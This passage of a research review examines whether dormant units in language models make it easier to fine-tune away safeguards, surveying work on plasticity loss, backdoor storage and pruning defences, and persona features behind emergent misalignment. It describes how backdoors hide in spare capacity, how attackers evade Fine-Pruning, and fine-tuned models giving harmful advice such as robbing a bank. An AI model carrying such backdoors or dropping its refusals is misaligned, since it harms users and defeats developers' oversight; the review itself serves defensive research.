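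Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning skills were already present. But they assume that an added vector can only amplify features the model already has. For a feed-forward unit, adding a constant vector to the input is roughly the same as changing its bias, so the vectors might also have turned on previously silent units. Counting the units that switched would help distinguish the reuse account from the spare-room account.

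### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

If weights move only slightly, one can predict the fine-tuned model from the gradients of the original. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ the new ones, and f(x; θ) the model's output on input x. Then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This approximation uses each unit's slope from before fine-tuning. A ReLU unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when it turns on, so the approximation breaks down if many important units switch. As long as it holds, off ReLU units contribute nothing and deeply dormant smooth units contribute almost nothing.

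Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently showed near-linear behaviour, though the threshold was fairly low: the linear version had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The linear version worked best when the prompt made the task resemble filling in a missing word, which the model had already learned to do. They also proved that when fine-tuning with plain gradient descent is near-linear, a low-rank adapter of sufficient rank produces almost the same training dynamics.

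Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves this regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss to keep a model closer to it. The paper's upper bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to 1/λ with it. Too strong a penalty makes fine-tuning less effective, and somebody tampering with a model has no reason to add one. DPO similarly keeps the new model's outputs near the old model's, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why its changes were so small and widely spread. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples usually has no such constraint, so its changes could be larger and more concentrated.

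### How many units switch?

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*. They ran eight Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models on medical articles, recorded which units had open gates, and compared the on/off patterns of the original models with those of their instruction-tuned and medical versions. The patterns differed little in any layer, though in Llama the difference rose sharply in the last few layers.

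Their measure, edit distance, may understate the change. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one pattern into the other. The patterns 01010101 and 10101010 differ at all eight positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first digit and adding a zero at the end turns the first into the second. A plain count of the units that switched would be easier to interpret.

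Other measures show much more turnover. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 most important units for each task in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For refusing requests, the two lists shared 17 units in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. Across all tasks, the overlap ranged from 8.5% to 29%. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) reports that new instruction-specific units appear after fine-tuning. These results are compatible with Tanwar and colleagues' finding, because a top-200 list can change a lot while nearly all units stay in the same state. Instruction tuning is also a much larger intervention than a narrow fine-tune.

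*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives another reason not to infer too much from overall similarity. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, its activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was only 0.71 for the features a sparse autoencoder extracted from those activations. Each feature turns on only above a threshold, so a small overall shift can switch many of them on or off. These features are not units, but near-threshold units could respond in the same way.

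### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms can operate together, but they leave different traces:

| Mechanism | What happens to the units | What a control experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Near-threshold units turn on | Those that switch were mostly close to zero beforehand | Freezing their incoming weights slows the fine-tune |
| Adam moves deeply dormant units | Their weights move about as far as those of active units | The movement largely disappears under plain gradient descent |
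| Earlier layers shift the inputs | Units turn on with their own weights unchanged | Freezing the silent units' weights makes little difference |
| Small negative activations add up | Units stay off while their outgoing weights change | Undoing only those outgoing changes removes part of the new behaviour |
| Fine-tuning is nearly linear | Few important units switch | Half the weight change gives about half the change in output |

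A first test needs only a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) scores each unit by adding up the absolute changes in its weights. In a version of Llama 3 trained to handle images, a small number of units had changed far more than the rest. Researchers could compare such scores with each unit's dormancy score and distance from the switching point before fine-tuning. This would show whether the units that change most had been often active, nearly off or deeply dormant. To compare on/off patterns, researchers should run both models on the same text. If each model generated its own answers, differences in the text would also affect the patterns.

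## Do networks with more dormant units learn new things more easily or less easily?

Research on loss of plasticity, the decline in a trained network's ability to learn, mostly finds that dormant units tend to accumulate in networks that are getting worse at learning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dormant units were spare capacity for learning new things. It is much less clear whether they cause the decline, or whether any of this applies to fine-tuning runs as short as those that remove safeguards.

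### Networks that play video games

Sokar and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games using DQN, which trains a network to estimate how much future score each move will bring. The share of units with a dormancy score of zero rose steadily during training, and units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant.

Dormant units seem to build up in a DQN mainly because it learns partly from its own estimates, so its targets keep changing. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number jumped at each shuffle. When they trained a DQN on a fixed set of recorded game play, the number still grew, but it fell once they also fixed the targets.

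They also tested learning directly by training a network with many dormant units to copy the outputs of a better player, then doing the same with a freshly initialised network. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and its dormant units kept increasing in number. This is the experiment most like fine-tuning, but the old network also differed from the fresh one in everything else that training changes, such as the size of its weights, so we can't tell whether dormancy caused the result.

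Their remedy, ReDo (short for "recycling dormant neurons"), runs alongside normal training:

1. Every 1,000 steps, compute each unit's dormancy score on a small batch of data.
2. Select the units that score at or below a threshold, usually 0.1.
3. Give these units new random incoming weights, drawn from the distribution that set the network's original weights.
4. Set their outgoing weights to zero and carry on training.

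Random outgoing weights worked less well because they disturbed the network's output.

ReDo helped most when the network was updated many times per step of play, which normally produces more dormant units and makes scores collapse. Across 17 games, ReDo prevented the collapse and did better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer. Recycling randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, ruined performance. Making the network two or four times wider helped only a little and left a similar percentage of units dormant. ReDo brought no gain on simulated robot tasks, possibly because those networks were already larger than necessary.

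Sokar and colleagues also tried deleting dormant units as they appeared, and the scores didn't change. This counts against the spare-capacity account, because a network that had been using its dormant units should have done worse without them. The network did no better without them either, which suggests a more precise version of the hindrance account: if dormant units mattered, it was because they left the network with fewer active units, not because their presence interfered with learning. These were ReLU units with zero output, which get no gradient, so we can infer little about near-threshold units from this result.

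Continual backpropagation, an older method from Dohare and colleagues, also resets little-used units, but it scores them by the size of their weights as well as their activity. Sokar and colleagues found that the two scores worked about equally well in their games. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early account of Dohare and colleagues' work, tracked networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged differently for each task. The number of dead units rose as learning got worse, and methods that kept units alive reduced the decline. The paper concludes that dead units "partially" explain the decline.

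### Language models that cycle through eight languages

Those networks were small, and their tasks or targets kept changing. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same decline in language models. They trained eight GPT-style models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, using 5 billion tokens for each language. After Russian, they returned to English with a new sample, and they ran up to 48 cycles. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors.

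After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text during this training. A smaller area means the copy learned Vietnamese faster. They reset the optimizer before each new language, so leftover optimizer settings can't explain the results.

Practice on other languages helped the larger models at first. The area shrank by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest. Eventually, though, all eight models became slower at learning Vietnamese, and the larger ones generally held out for longer. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a law to the point at which each model began to get worse:

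T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The fit is rough:

| Parameters (millions) | Observed start of decline (blocks) | Start according to the law (blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
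| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

The three models that they also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages eventually got worse too, so switching languages wasn't necessary for the decline. This matters because developers usually pre-train on a mixture, and because Sokar and colleagues had found few dormant units in networks with fixed targets.

Dormant units increased in some of the models and were concentrated in one layer. More than 95% of the units were dormant in the eighth of nine layers in the 53-million-parameter model, and nearly 80% in the tenth of eleven layers in the 106-million-parameter model. Both are the second-to-last layer, whereas the dead units in OPT were all in the first half of the network.

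Because the dormancy score is relative, a figure of 95% means that the other 5% of units produced more than 99% of the layer's total activation. This could happen because most units became much less active or because a few became extremely active, so the figure doesn't mean that the layer had shut down.

The 12-million-parameter model is the strongest evidence against a simple link between dormant units and loss of plasticity. Of the three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined most closely, it lost the most plasticity. It kept getting worse after the fifth cycle, even though its share of dormant units stopped rising. Other possible causes fit the results no better. The average size of the weights grew in the 53-million-parameter model while it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, and shrank in the 106-million-parameter model for part of its decline. Hernandez-Garcia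 and colleagues call their measurements correlational and say they found no "smoking gun".

The effects were also small. For the 27-million-parameter model, the area was 2% larger when the last language before the test was Japanese than when it was English. That difference is about as large as the largest model's gain from all its practice.

### Models that trained for too long

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied a similar decline in a larger model. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different stages of pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was as much as 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Models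 with 7 billion parameters showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

Both results fit the law of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, in which the decline starts at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. By this law, Llama-3-8B would already be past that point, since Springer and colleagues report that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But this extrapolates a rough fit to a model about 25 times larger than any used to make it, and to a different kind of training.

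To find out why longer pre-training hurt, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models for different lengths of time, then added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also damaged these predictions more in models that had trained for longer. Longer pre-training did less harm to performance on the new tasks than to predictions of web text. When they chose the best learning rate for each model, very long pre-training worsened performance on only two of the six tasks they plotted.

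"Harder to fine-tune" here mostly means harder to fine-tune without damaging something else the model has learned. Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards, and an attacker may not mind some loss of quality elsewhere. If refusals are as fragile as other knowledge, a model that was trained for too long could be easier to corrupt even though it learns new tasks less well.

Springer and colleagues did not count dormant units or measure safety. One of their fine-tuning datasets, Anthropic-HH, comes from work on training helpful and harmless assistants, but they measured only answer quality and performance on general tests.

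### Cause or symptom?

The best evidence that dormancy causes slow learning is that recycling dormant units often helps. But recycling also puts new random weights into the network, which could help for reasons unrelated to dormancy. Resetting randomly chosen units doesn't help, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because resetting active units destroys what the network has already learned.

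Studies that compare several explanations suggest that loss of plasticity has no single cause. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several candidates, including the number of inactive units and the size of the weights. Higher values of each went with better learning on some constructed problems and worse learning on others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) likewise found that no earlier explanation, including dormant units, held in every setting, and it proposes changes in the curvature of the loss instead. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to shrinking gradients. A game-playing network usually trains on a growing store of past play, so after k rounds the newest round makes up only 1/k of the data and has little influence on the gradient. That mechanism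 would not apply to fine-tuning a language model on new data alone.

Dormancy must matter at the extreme, since a network made up almost entirely of dead units can't learn. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) makes this point but also shows dead units appearing in reaction to a new task. In a small network, their number jumped right after the switch, and then some of them recovered.

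Dormancy that begins as a symptom of plasticity loss can also become a cause of it. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which sustains plasticity by controlling how often units fire, notes that weight decay keeps shrinking a dormant unit's weights because no gradient counteracts it. This can leave the unit's incoming and outgoing weights both close to zero. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes such weights as "mutually frozen", because the gradient on each depends on the other.

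A simplified mathematical model in Springer and colleagues' paper has the same property. The model is a two-layer network without activation functions that learns features one at a time during pre-training. Features still at zero when pre-training ends stay at zero throughout fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can only strengthen or weaken features the network has already learned. This fits the reuse account, though a network without activation functions has no dormant units in the usual sense.

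On balance, heavy dormancy looks like a symptom, as Klein and colleagues cautioned it might be, but one that can make the trouble worse.

### Activity may be the wrong thing to measure

Part of the confusion may come from the dormancy score, which measures how active a unit is now rather than how well it can learn. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the formula but replace the size of a unit's activation with the size of the gradient that reaches it. They count a unit as inactive if its gradient is much smaller than the average for its layer.

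The two scores can give very different results. Liu and colleagues compared them in a network that was learning to make a simulated dog walk. ReDo, which relies on activity, missed many units that had stopped learning and reset many that were still learning well. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to parallel branches whose outputs are summed, normalisation layers, and activation functions other than ReLU. Current language models have all three, so activity may also be a poor measure of which of their units can still learn.

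*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025), which studies small networks for video streaming, counts a unit as silent only if its output and its gradient are both zero. A unit with zero output may still be able to learn. For example, a SiLU unit with a pre-activation of zero outputs zero, but the slope there is one half.

Gradients also help to identify near-threshold units. SiLU units with pre-activations of −0.05 and −5 have similar dormancy scores, but their slopes are about 0.475 and −0.027. Other things being equal, the gradient on the near-threshold unit's incoming weights is about 18 times as large. If a small fine-tune does recruit quiet units, it should recruit near-threshold ones first.

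To predict how easily a model can be tampered with, one would have to measure gradients on the kind of data an attacker would use. A unit that gets almost no gradient from Vietnamese text might get a large one from examples of insecure code.

### Learning Vietnamese and learning to misbehave

Even if dormant units did slow the learning of a new language, they might not slow a harmful fine-tune, partly because a fine-tune uses far less text. A model that learns slowly over billions of tokens could still change quickly over the first million. The Vietnamese test lasted 9,537 steps of about half a million tokens each. A harmful dataset of 6,000 examples, each 300 tokens long, would total 1.8 million tokens, or less than four of those steps. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the loss only every 95 steps, so they would have had no measurement in that range. An attacker would use smaller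 batches and might take several hundred steps, but would still train on far less text than the Vietnamese test used.

The tasks also differ in how much the model has to learn. Training a model on Vietnamese teaches it words and grammar it mostly hasn't seen. A model that learns to give harmful answers may already know everything it needs from pre-training, and only have to use that knowledge where it used to refuse. The good results from training only bias terms suggest that such changes need very little new learning.

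In the Vietnamese test, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also didn't measure what each copy forgot, only how fast it learned Vietnamese. This matters because removing a safeguard largely means making a model lose something. A network can be poor at learning and still forget quickly, and experiments by Springer and colleagues suggest that long training makes models more like this.

The plasticity research gives little reason to think that dormant units help a network learn, which is one assumption behind the claim that models with many of them are easier to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. The claim could still be true, because the long training that can produce dormant units may also make safeguards more fragile.

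### The missing test

As of December 2026, no study appears to have tested the claim directly. One of the closest is *NLSR* (2024), which deals with harmful fine-tuning at the level of single units in models such as Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. But it focuses on safety-critical units and does not examine how many dormant units a model has.

Researchers could run a first test on the released versions of OLMo-1B, which come from many stages of its pre-training. They could give each version the same safety training and measure its dormant units by both activity and gradient. They could then compare how quickly the same harmful fine-tune changes each version.

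Longer training changes much more than dormancy, so a correlation across these versions would not show that dormancy affects how easily a model is corrupted. Comparing two models from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could help, although they are so small that researchers would probably have to use a very simple safeguard. After the fifth cycle, the 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity without gaining dormant units, while the 53-million-parameter model gained many. If later versions of both became easier to corrupt, dormant units would be an unlikely explanation. If only the larger model did, dormant units would be a more plausible explanation, though the difference in size could also be responsible.

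## Does unused capacity give harmful behaviour a place to be stored?

The best support for the spare-room account comes from research on backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, image or sound, appears in its input, and then does what an attacker has trained it to do. The attacker wants the model's other behaviour to stay the same, since a visible loss of quality would reveal the backdoor. Units that are inactive on ordinary input therefore look like an ideal place to put it.

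### Deleting the quietest units

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this idea. They worked with three backdoored ReLU classifiers. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person of the attacker's choice, a speech recogniser got spoken digits wrong when a certain noise was present, and a traffic-sign detector misread signs with a Post-it note on them. They reasoned that a network that could learn a backdoor and still do its normal job well must have had spare capacity. Unit activity seemed to confirm this, because triggered inputs activated units that clean inputs left silent.

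Their defence has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean data and record the average activation of each unit in one late layer.
2. Delete the quietest unit, then the next quietest, and so on.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean data has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune what is left on clean data.

The first deletions changed nothing. After 68% to 82% of the layer's units had gone, the backdoor suddenly stopped working well, while accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which each attack succeeded:

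| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

The full defence never lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Fine-tuning alone did poorly at removing backdoors from the speech and traffic sign models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ReLU units that are off on every clean input and so receive no gradient. By the same reasoning, safety training on ordinary prompts would not remove a backdoor stored in such units. However, fine-tuning alone completely removed the face recogniser's backdoor, which doesn't fit this explanation.

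### Backdoors in busy units

Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the pruning step. They trained new versions of the three networks in which the backdoor shared its units with normal behaviour and the remaining units were left inactive as decoys. In the face recogniser, about 84% of the layer's units were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. The attacks still succeeded on 99.8%, 78% and 90% of triggered inputs.

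Pruning now removed the decoys first. By the time it disabled the backdoor in the face recogniser, accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%. Adding fine-tuning still reduced the three success rates to 0%, 0% and 37%, because fine-tuning on clean data changes the units that data activates. But a backdoor evidently doesn't need dormant units, which makes pruning a model before release look less promising.

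In that experiment, the attacker had to plan for the defence, but Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, found that different training settings can have the same effect. They varied settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and found versions of the sunglasses backdoor whose units also responded to clean faces. After pruning and fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. Of the nine kinds of backdoor they tried, the defence brought the success rate below 20% for only one. Garg had co-written the 2018 paper, so the test was unlikely to be biased against the defence.

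*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Deleting the quietest units until accuracy fell by four points left attack success unchanged in three of the cases tested. The largest drop in attack success was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. The paper's explanation is that the attack leaves the training labels correct, so the network has to learn the trigger with the same units that it uses for clean examples. Correct labels can't be the whole explanation, because the one backdoor that Veldanda and Garg suppressed also came from an attack with correct labels.

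A newer defence for language models, described in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), first searches for a string that acts as a trigger, then looks for units whose average activity changes sharply when that string is present. It can select a unit whether or not the unit is quiet on ordinary text. Across six models, weakening about 0.1% of the units cut attack success by more than 95% relative to its starting level, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

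### Memorization capacity

These failures are not puzzling if unused capacity and dormant units are different things. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define unused capacity without mentioning units. Their "memorization capacity" is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, outside the real data, that a type of model could label in any way while still labelling the real data correctly.

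Suppose a spam filter gives each email a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and lets it through if the score is positive. Here x₁ is 1 for legitimate emails and −1 for spam, and x₂ counts a strange character that no real email contains. Filters with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) both classify every real email correctly, because x₂ is always zero. But if a spammer adds the character once, the second filter gives the email a score of −1 + 3 = 2 and lets it through, while the first still blocks it. The model can treat such emails either way without making a mistake on real ones, so its memorization capacity is at least one.

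Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about poisoning attacks, in which somebody adds mislabelled examples containing a trigger to the training data:

- If the memorization capacity is at least one, counting only groups of inputs that the permitted triggers can produce, then some poisoning attack succeeds with high probability.
- If that capacity is zero, no poisoning attack can succeed.

An attack succeeds if the trained model does well on real data but gives the attacker's label to nearly all triggered inputs. The theorems apply to models that sort inputs into two classes and fit their training data perfectly. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of a large training set. A capacity of k also leaves room for k different triggers at once.

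Some simple models have a capacity of zero. The spam filter would if real emails took every combination of values of x₁ and x₂, because any shift in the line between spam and legitimate email would then misclassify some of them. Large models have capacities far above zero. Manoj and Blum show that a linear model with d weights has a capacity of at least d − s if its data vary in only s dimensions and its two classes are clearly separated. For 1,000 weights and data that vary in 100 dimensions, the capacity is at least 900.

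Nobody has proved a similar figure for transformers. But a large language model has billions of weights, and real text covers a tiny fraction of the possible strings of tokens, so it seems very unlikely that its capacity is zero. A developer wouldn't want it to be zero, because a model that couldn't attach a new response to an unfamiliar string would have trouble learning a new name.

The spare weight in the spam filter closely resembles the outgoing weight of a dormant unit. If x₂ were the activation of a unit that is dead on all real data, training on real data would not constrain the unit's outgoing weight, and deleting the unit would remove the spare capacity.

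A model can also have spare capacity when all its units are active. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real emails, with both 1 for legitimate emails and both −1 for spam. Filters with weights (1, 0) and (−3, 4) then give the same score to every real email. If a trigger changes x₂ to zero in a spam email, the first filter gives it a score of −1 and the second gives it a score of 3. Both features are active on every real email, so a defender looking for inactive features to prune would find none. The spare capacity lies in how a filter responds to combinations of feature values that never occur in real data. A backdoor that shares its units with normal behaviour could use this kind of capacity.

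### New facts in quiet memory slots

Little-used parameters can also store harmless things. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach a language model new facts without making it forget old ones. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, a table of a million memory slots replaces one feed-forward layer. Each slot has a key and a value, much like a unit, but for each token the model reads only the slots whose keys match best.

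During fine-tuning, they update only those slots that the new text uses far more than general text does. For each batch of new text, the score of slot i is

scoreᵢ = (share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

where N is the number of batches in a sample of general text and nᵢ is the number of those batches that read the slot. They used 1,000 general batches. A slot that gets 2% of the new reads but appears in 999 of the general batches scores about 0.00002. A slot that gets 1% of the new reads and appears in only 9 general batches scores about 0.046, so it comes far ahead in the ranking.

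Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating the 500 top-ranked slots at each step. They then measured forgetting on separate general-knowledge questions. The model's score fell by 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA fine-tuning and 89% after full fine-tuning. It also learned the new facts at least as well as it did with those two methods. When they ranked slots only by how heavily the new text used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more.

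A follow-up on a smaller model found a less generous trade-off. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained it on medical exam questions:

| Method | Medical exam accuracy (%) | Perplexity on general text (lower is better) | Trivia accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
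| Before training | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The model with sparse memory forgot almost nothing, but it gained only 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. It may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

The memory also added capacity that the original model didn't have. When Gupta and colleagues used it to replace existing feed-forward layers, exam accuracy rose by only about 1 point, while perplexity rose by about 26%. A month earlier, the same group had reported better results with replacement on trivia questions, with little forgetting, in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026).

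These experiments are good evidence that rarely used parameters can store new knowledge without disturbing old knowledge. The parallel with dormant units is imperfect, because the chosen slots are used little on general text but heavily on the new text. They are closer to specialised units that the fine-tuning data happens to activate than to dead units.

### What dormant units can hold and what training puts there

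Dense language models lack such memory tables, but *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), from Microsoft, reports that a few dormant units in these models can carry a triggered harmful behaviour with little effect on ordinary output.

Dormant units can hold a behaviour, but this doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning puts it there. In the memory experiments, Lin and colleagues had to restrict training to the quiet slots. When they let training update every slot the model read while processing the new text, the model forgot much more, even though a million slots were available. Ordinary fine-tuning has no rule that steers updates towards quiet parameters.

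Backdoors learned in ordinary training also seem to rely on existing components. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had inserted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, which makes the models switch from English to French or German when they see a three-word Latin phrase. Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that contributed most to the triggered switch and the ten that contributed most to producing the same language in ordinary text. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were on both lists, while almost no overlap would be expected by chance.

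This doesn't rule out a role for dormant units. The models detected the phrase within the first quarter of their layers, and the dead units in OPT were also in its early layers. A previously idle unit could detect the phrase while attention heads already in use produce the response. Lasnier and colleagues studied only attention heads and leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compare training and editing more directly. They found five features in Qwen3-8B that several backdoors shared, and tested them on a backdoor that makes the model misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. Suppressing the most effective feature cut attack success by 96% when the backdoor came from training a low-rank adapter, but by only 42% when it came from editing the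 weights directly. This is a single behaviour, and features are not units, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a behaviour edited into a model's weights is stored where training would have put it.

Of all harmful behaviours, backdoors also suit dormant units best, because a backdoor has to stay hidden until its trigger appears. Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to everyday questions, so the units that produce it must affect the output on everyday text. Units that were dormant before fine-tuning could contribute only if fine-tuning made them affect that output too. The main advantage of using spare capacity is that it leaves old behaviour undisturbed, which matters much less to someone who wants to remove a model's refusals.

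## Which parts of a model do narrow harmful fine-tunes change?

The parts of a model that produce emergent misalignment may have been inactive before the fine-tune, or already active and then strengthened by it. Most studies examine features rather than individual units. They find that harmful fine-tunes largely change the activity of features the model already had, although at least one of those features was nearly inactive on ordinary requests.

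### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad examples. One set contained insecure code, and each of the others contained incorrect advice on a single topic, such as health or car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank.

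They then looked for the features behind the change:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. It learned 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and averaged each feature's activation in each model.
3. They ranked the features by how much this average had risen and kept the top 1,000.
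4. They tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering changes no weights.

They found ten features that could make the original model give harmful answers. Steering the fine-tuned models away from these features made their answers less harmful. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", activates most strongly in pre-training text on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), especially those in which the user tells the model to play a character without rules.

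The toxic persona feature was barely active on ordinary instructions. In random pairs of one character-based jailbreak and one ordinary instruction, its peak activation was higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time. If the feature had been a single unit, a dormancy test on ordinary requests might well have flagged it as spare, even though it had a clear function on other text.

Training would strengthen this existing feature because doing so is a quick way to fit bad advice. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards it, the loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. The change is also easy to reverse. A model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers after 35 training steps on secure code.

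The method is better at finding old features than new ones, because the autoencoder learned its features from the base model. If fine-tuning had created an entirely new direction, the autoencoder could only have represented it as a mixture of old ones. The steering results show that old features have a large effect on the behaviour, but they don't rule out a contribution from new ones.

### Features that weaken

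The same fine-tunes also reduce the activation of features that were highly active before. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features whose activation fell most. Many of those that could undo the misalignment relate to answering questions or giving advice. The most effective, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is the most active feature on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of the answers were incoherent.

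Suppressing many of these features in the original model, however, caused little misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and describes the toxic persona and similar features as active drivers of misalignment.

Emergent misalignment may not be mainly an erosion of safety training. Wang and colleagues ran the same supervised fine-tunes on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. But the version without refusal training was still a helpful assistant, so the fine-tunes could have eroded its assistant persona instead.

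Vetter and colleagues found that steering can also cause misalignment in open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature for harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. When they steered three of their four models with features chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most, this almost never caused misalignment, and the size of a feature's shift didn't predict its effect. Many of the parts that change most in a harmful fine-tune may therefore have little to do with the harm.

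### Training without the persona

If fine-tuning relies on a persona the model already has, removing that persona during training should prevent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Nadaf first located the persona in the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains, including code and sport, and kept the four main directions for each. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so random sets of four directions barely overlap, scoring about 0.0008 on a scale where identical sets score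 1. The sets from different domains scored 0.51 on average.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while removing the persona from its activations at three layers. If u₁ to u₄ are perpendicular directions of length 1, removing them from an activation vector x gives

x − (u₁ · x)u₁ − (u₂ · x)u₂ − (u₃ · x)u₃ − (u₄ · x)u₄

Nadaf also tried the reverse, adding the persona to the original model:

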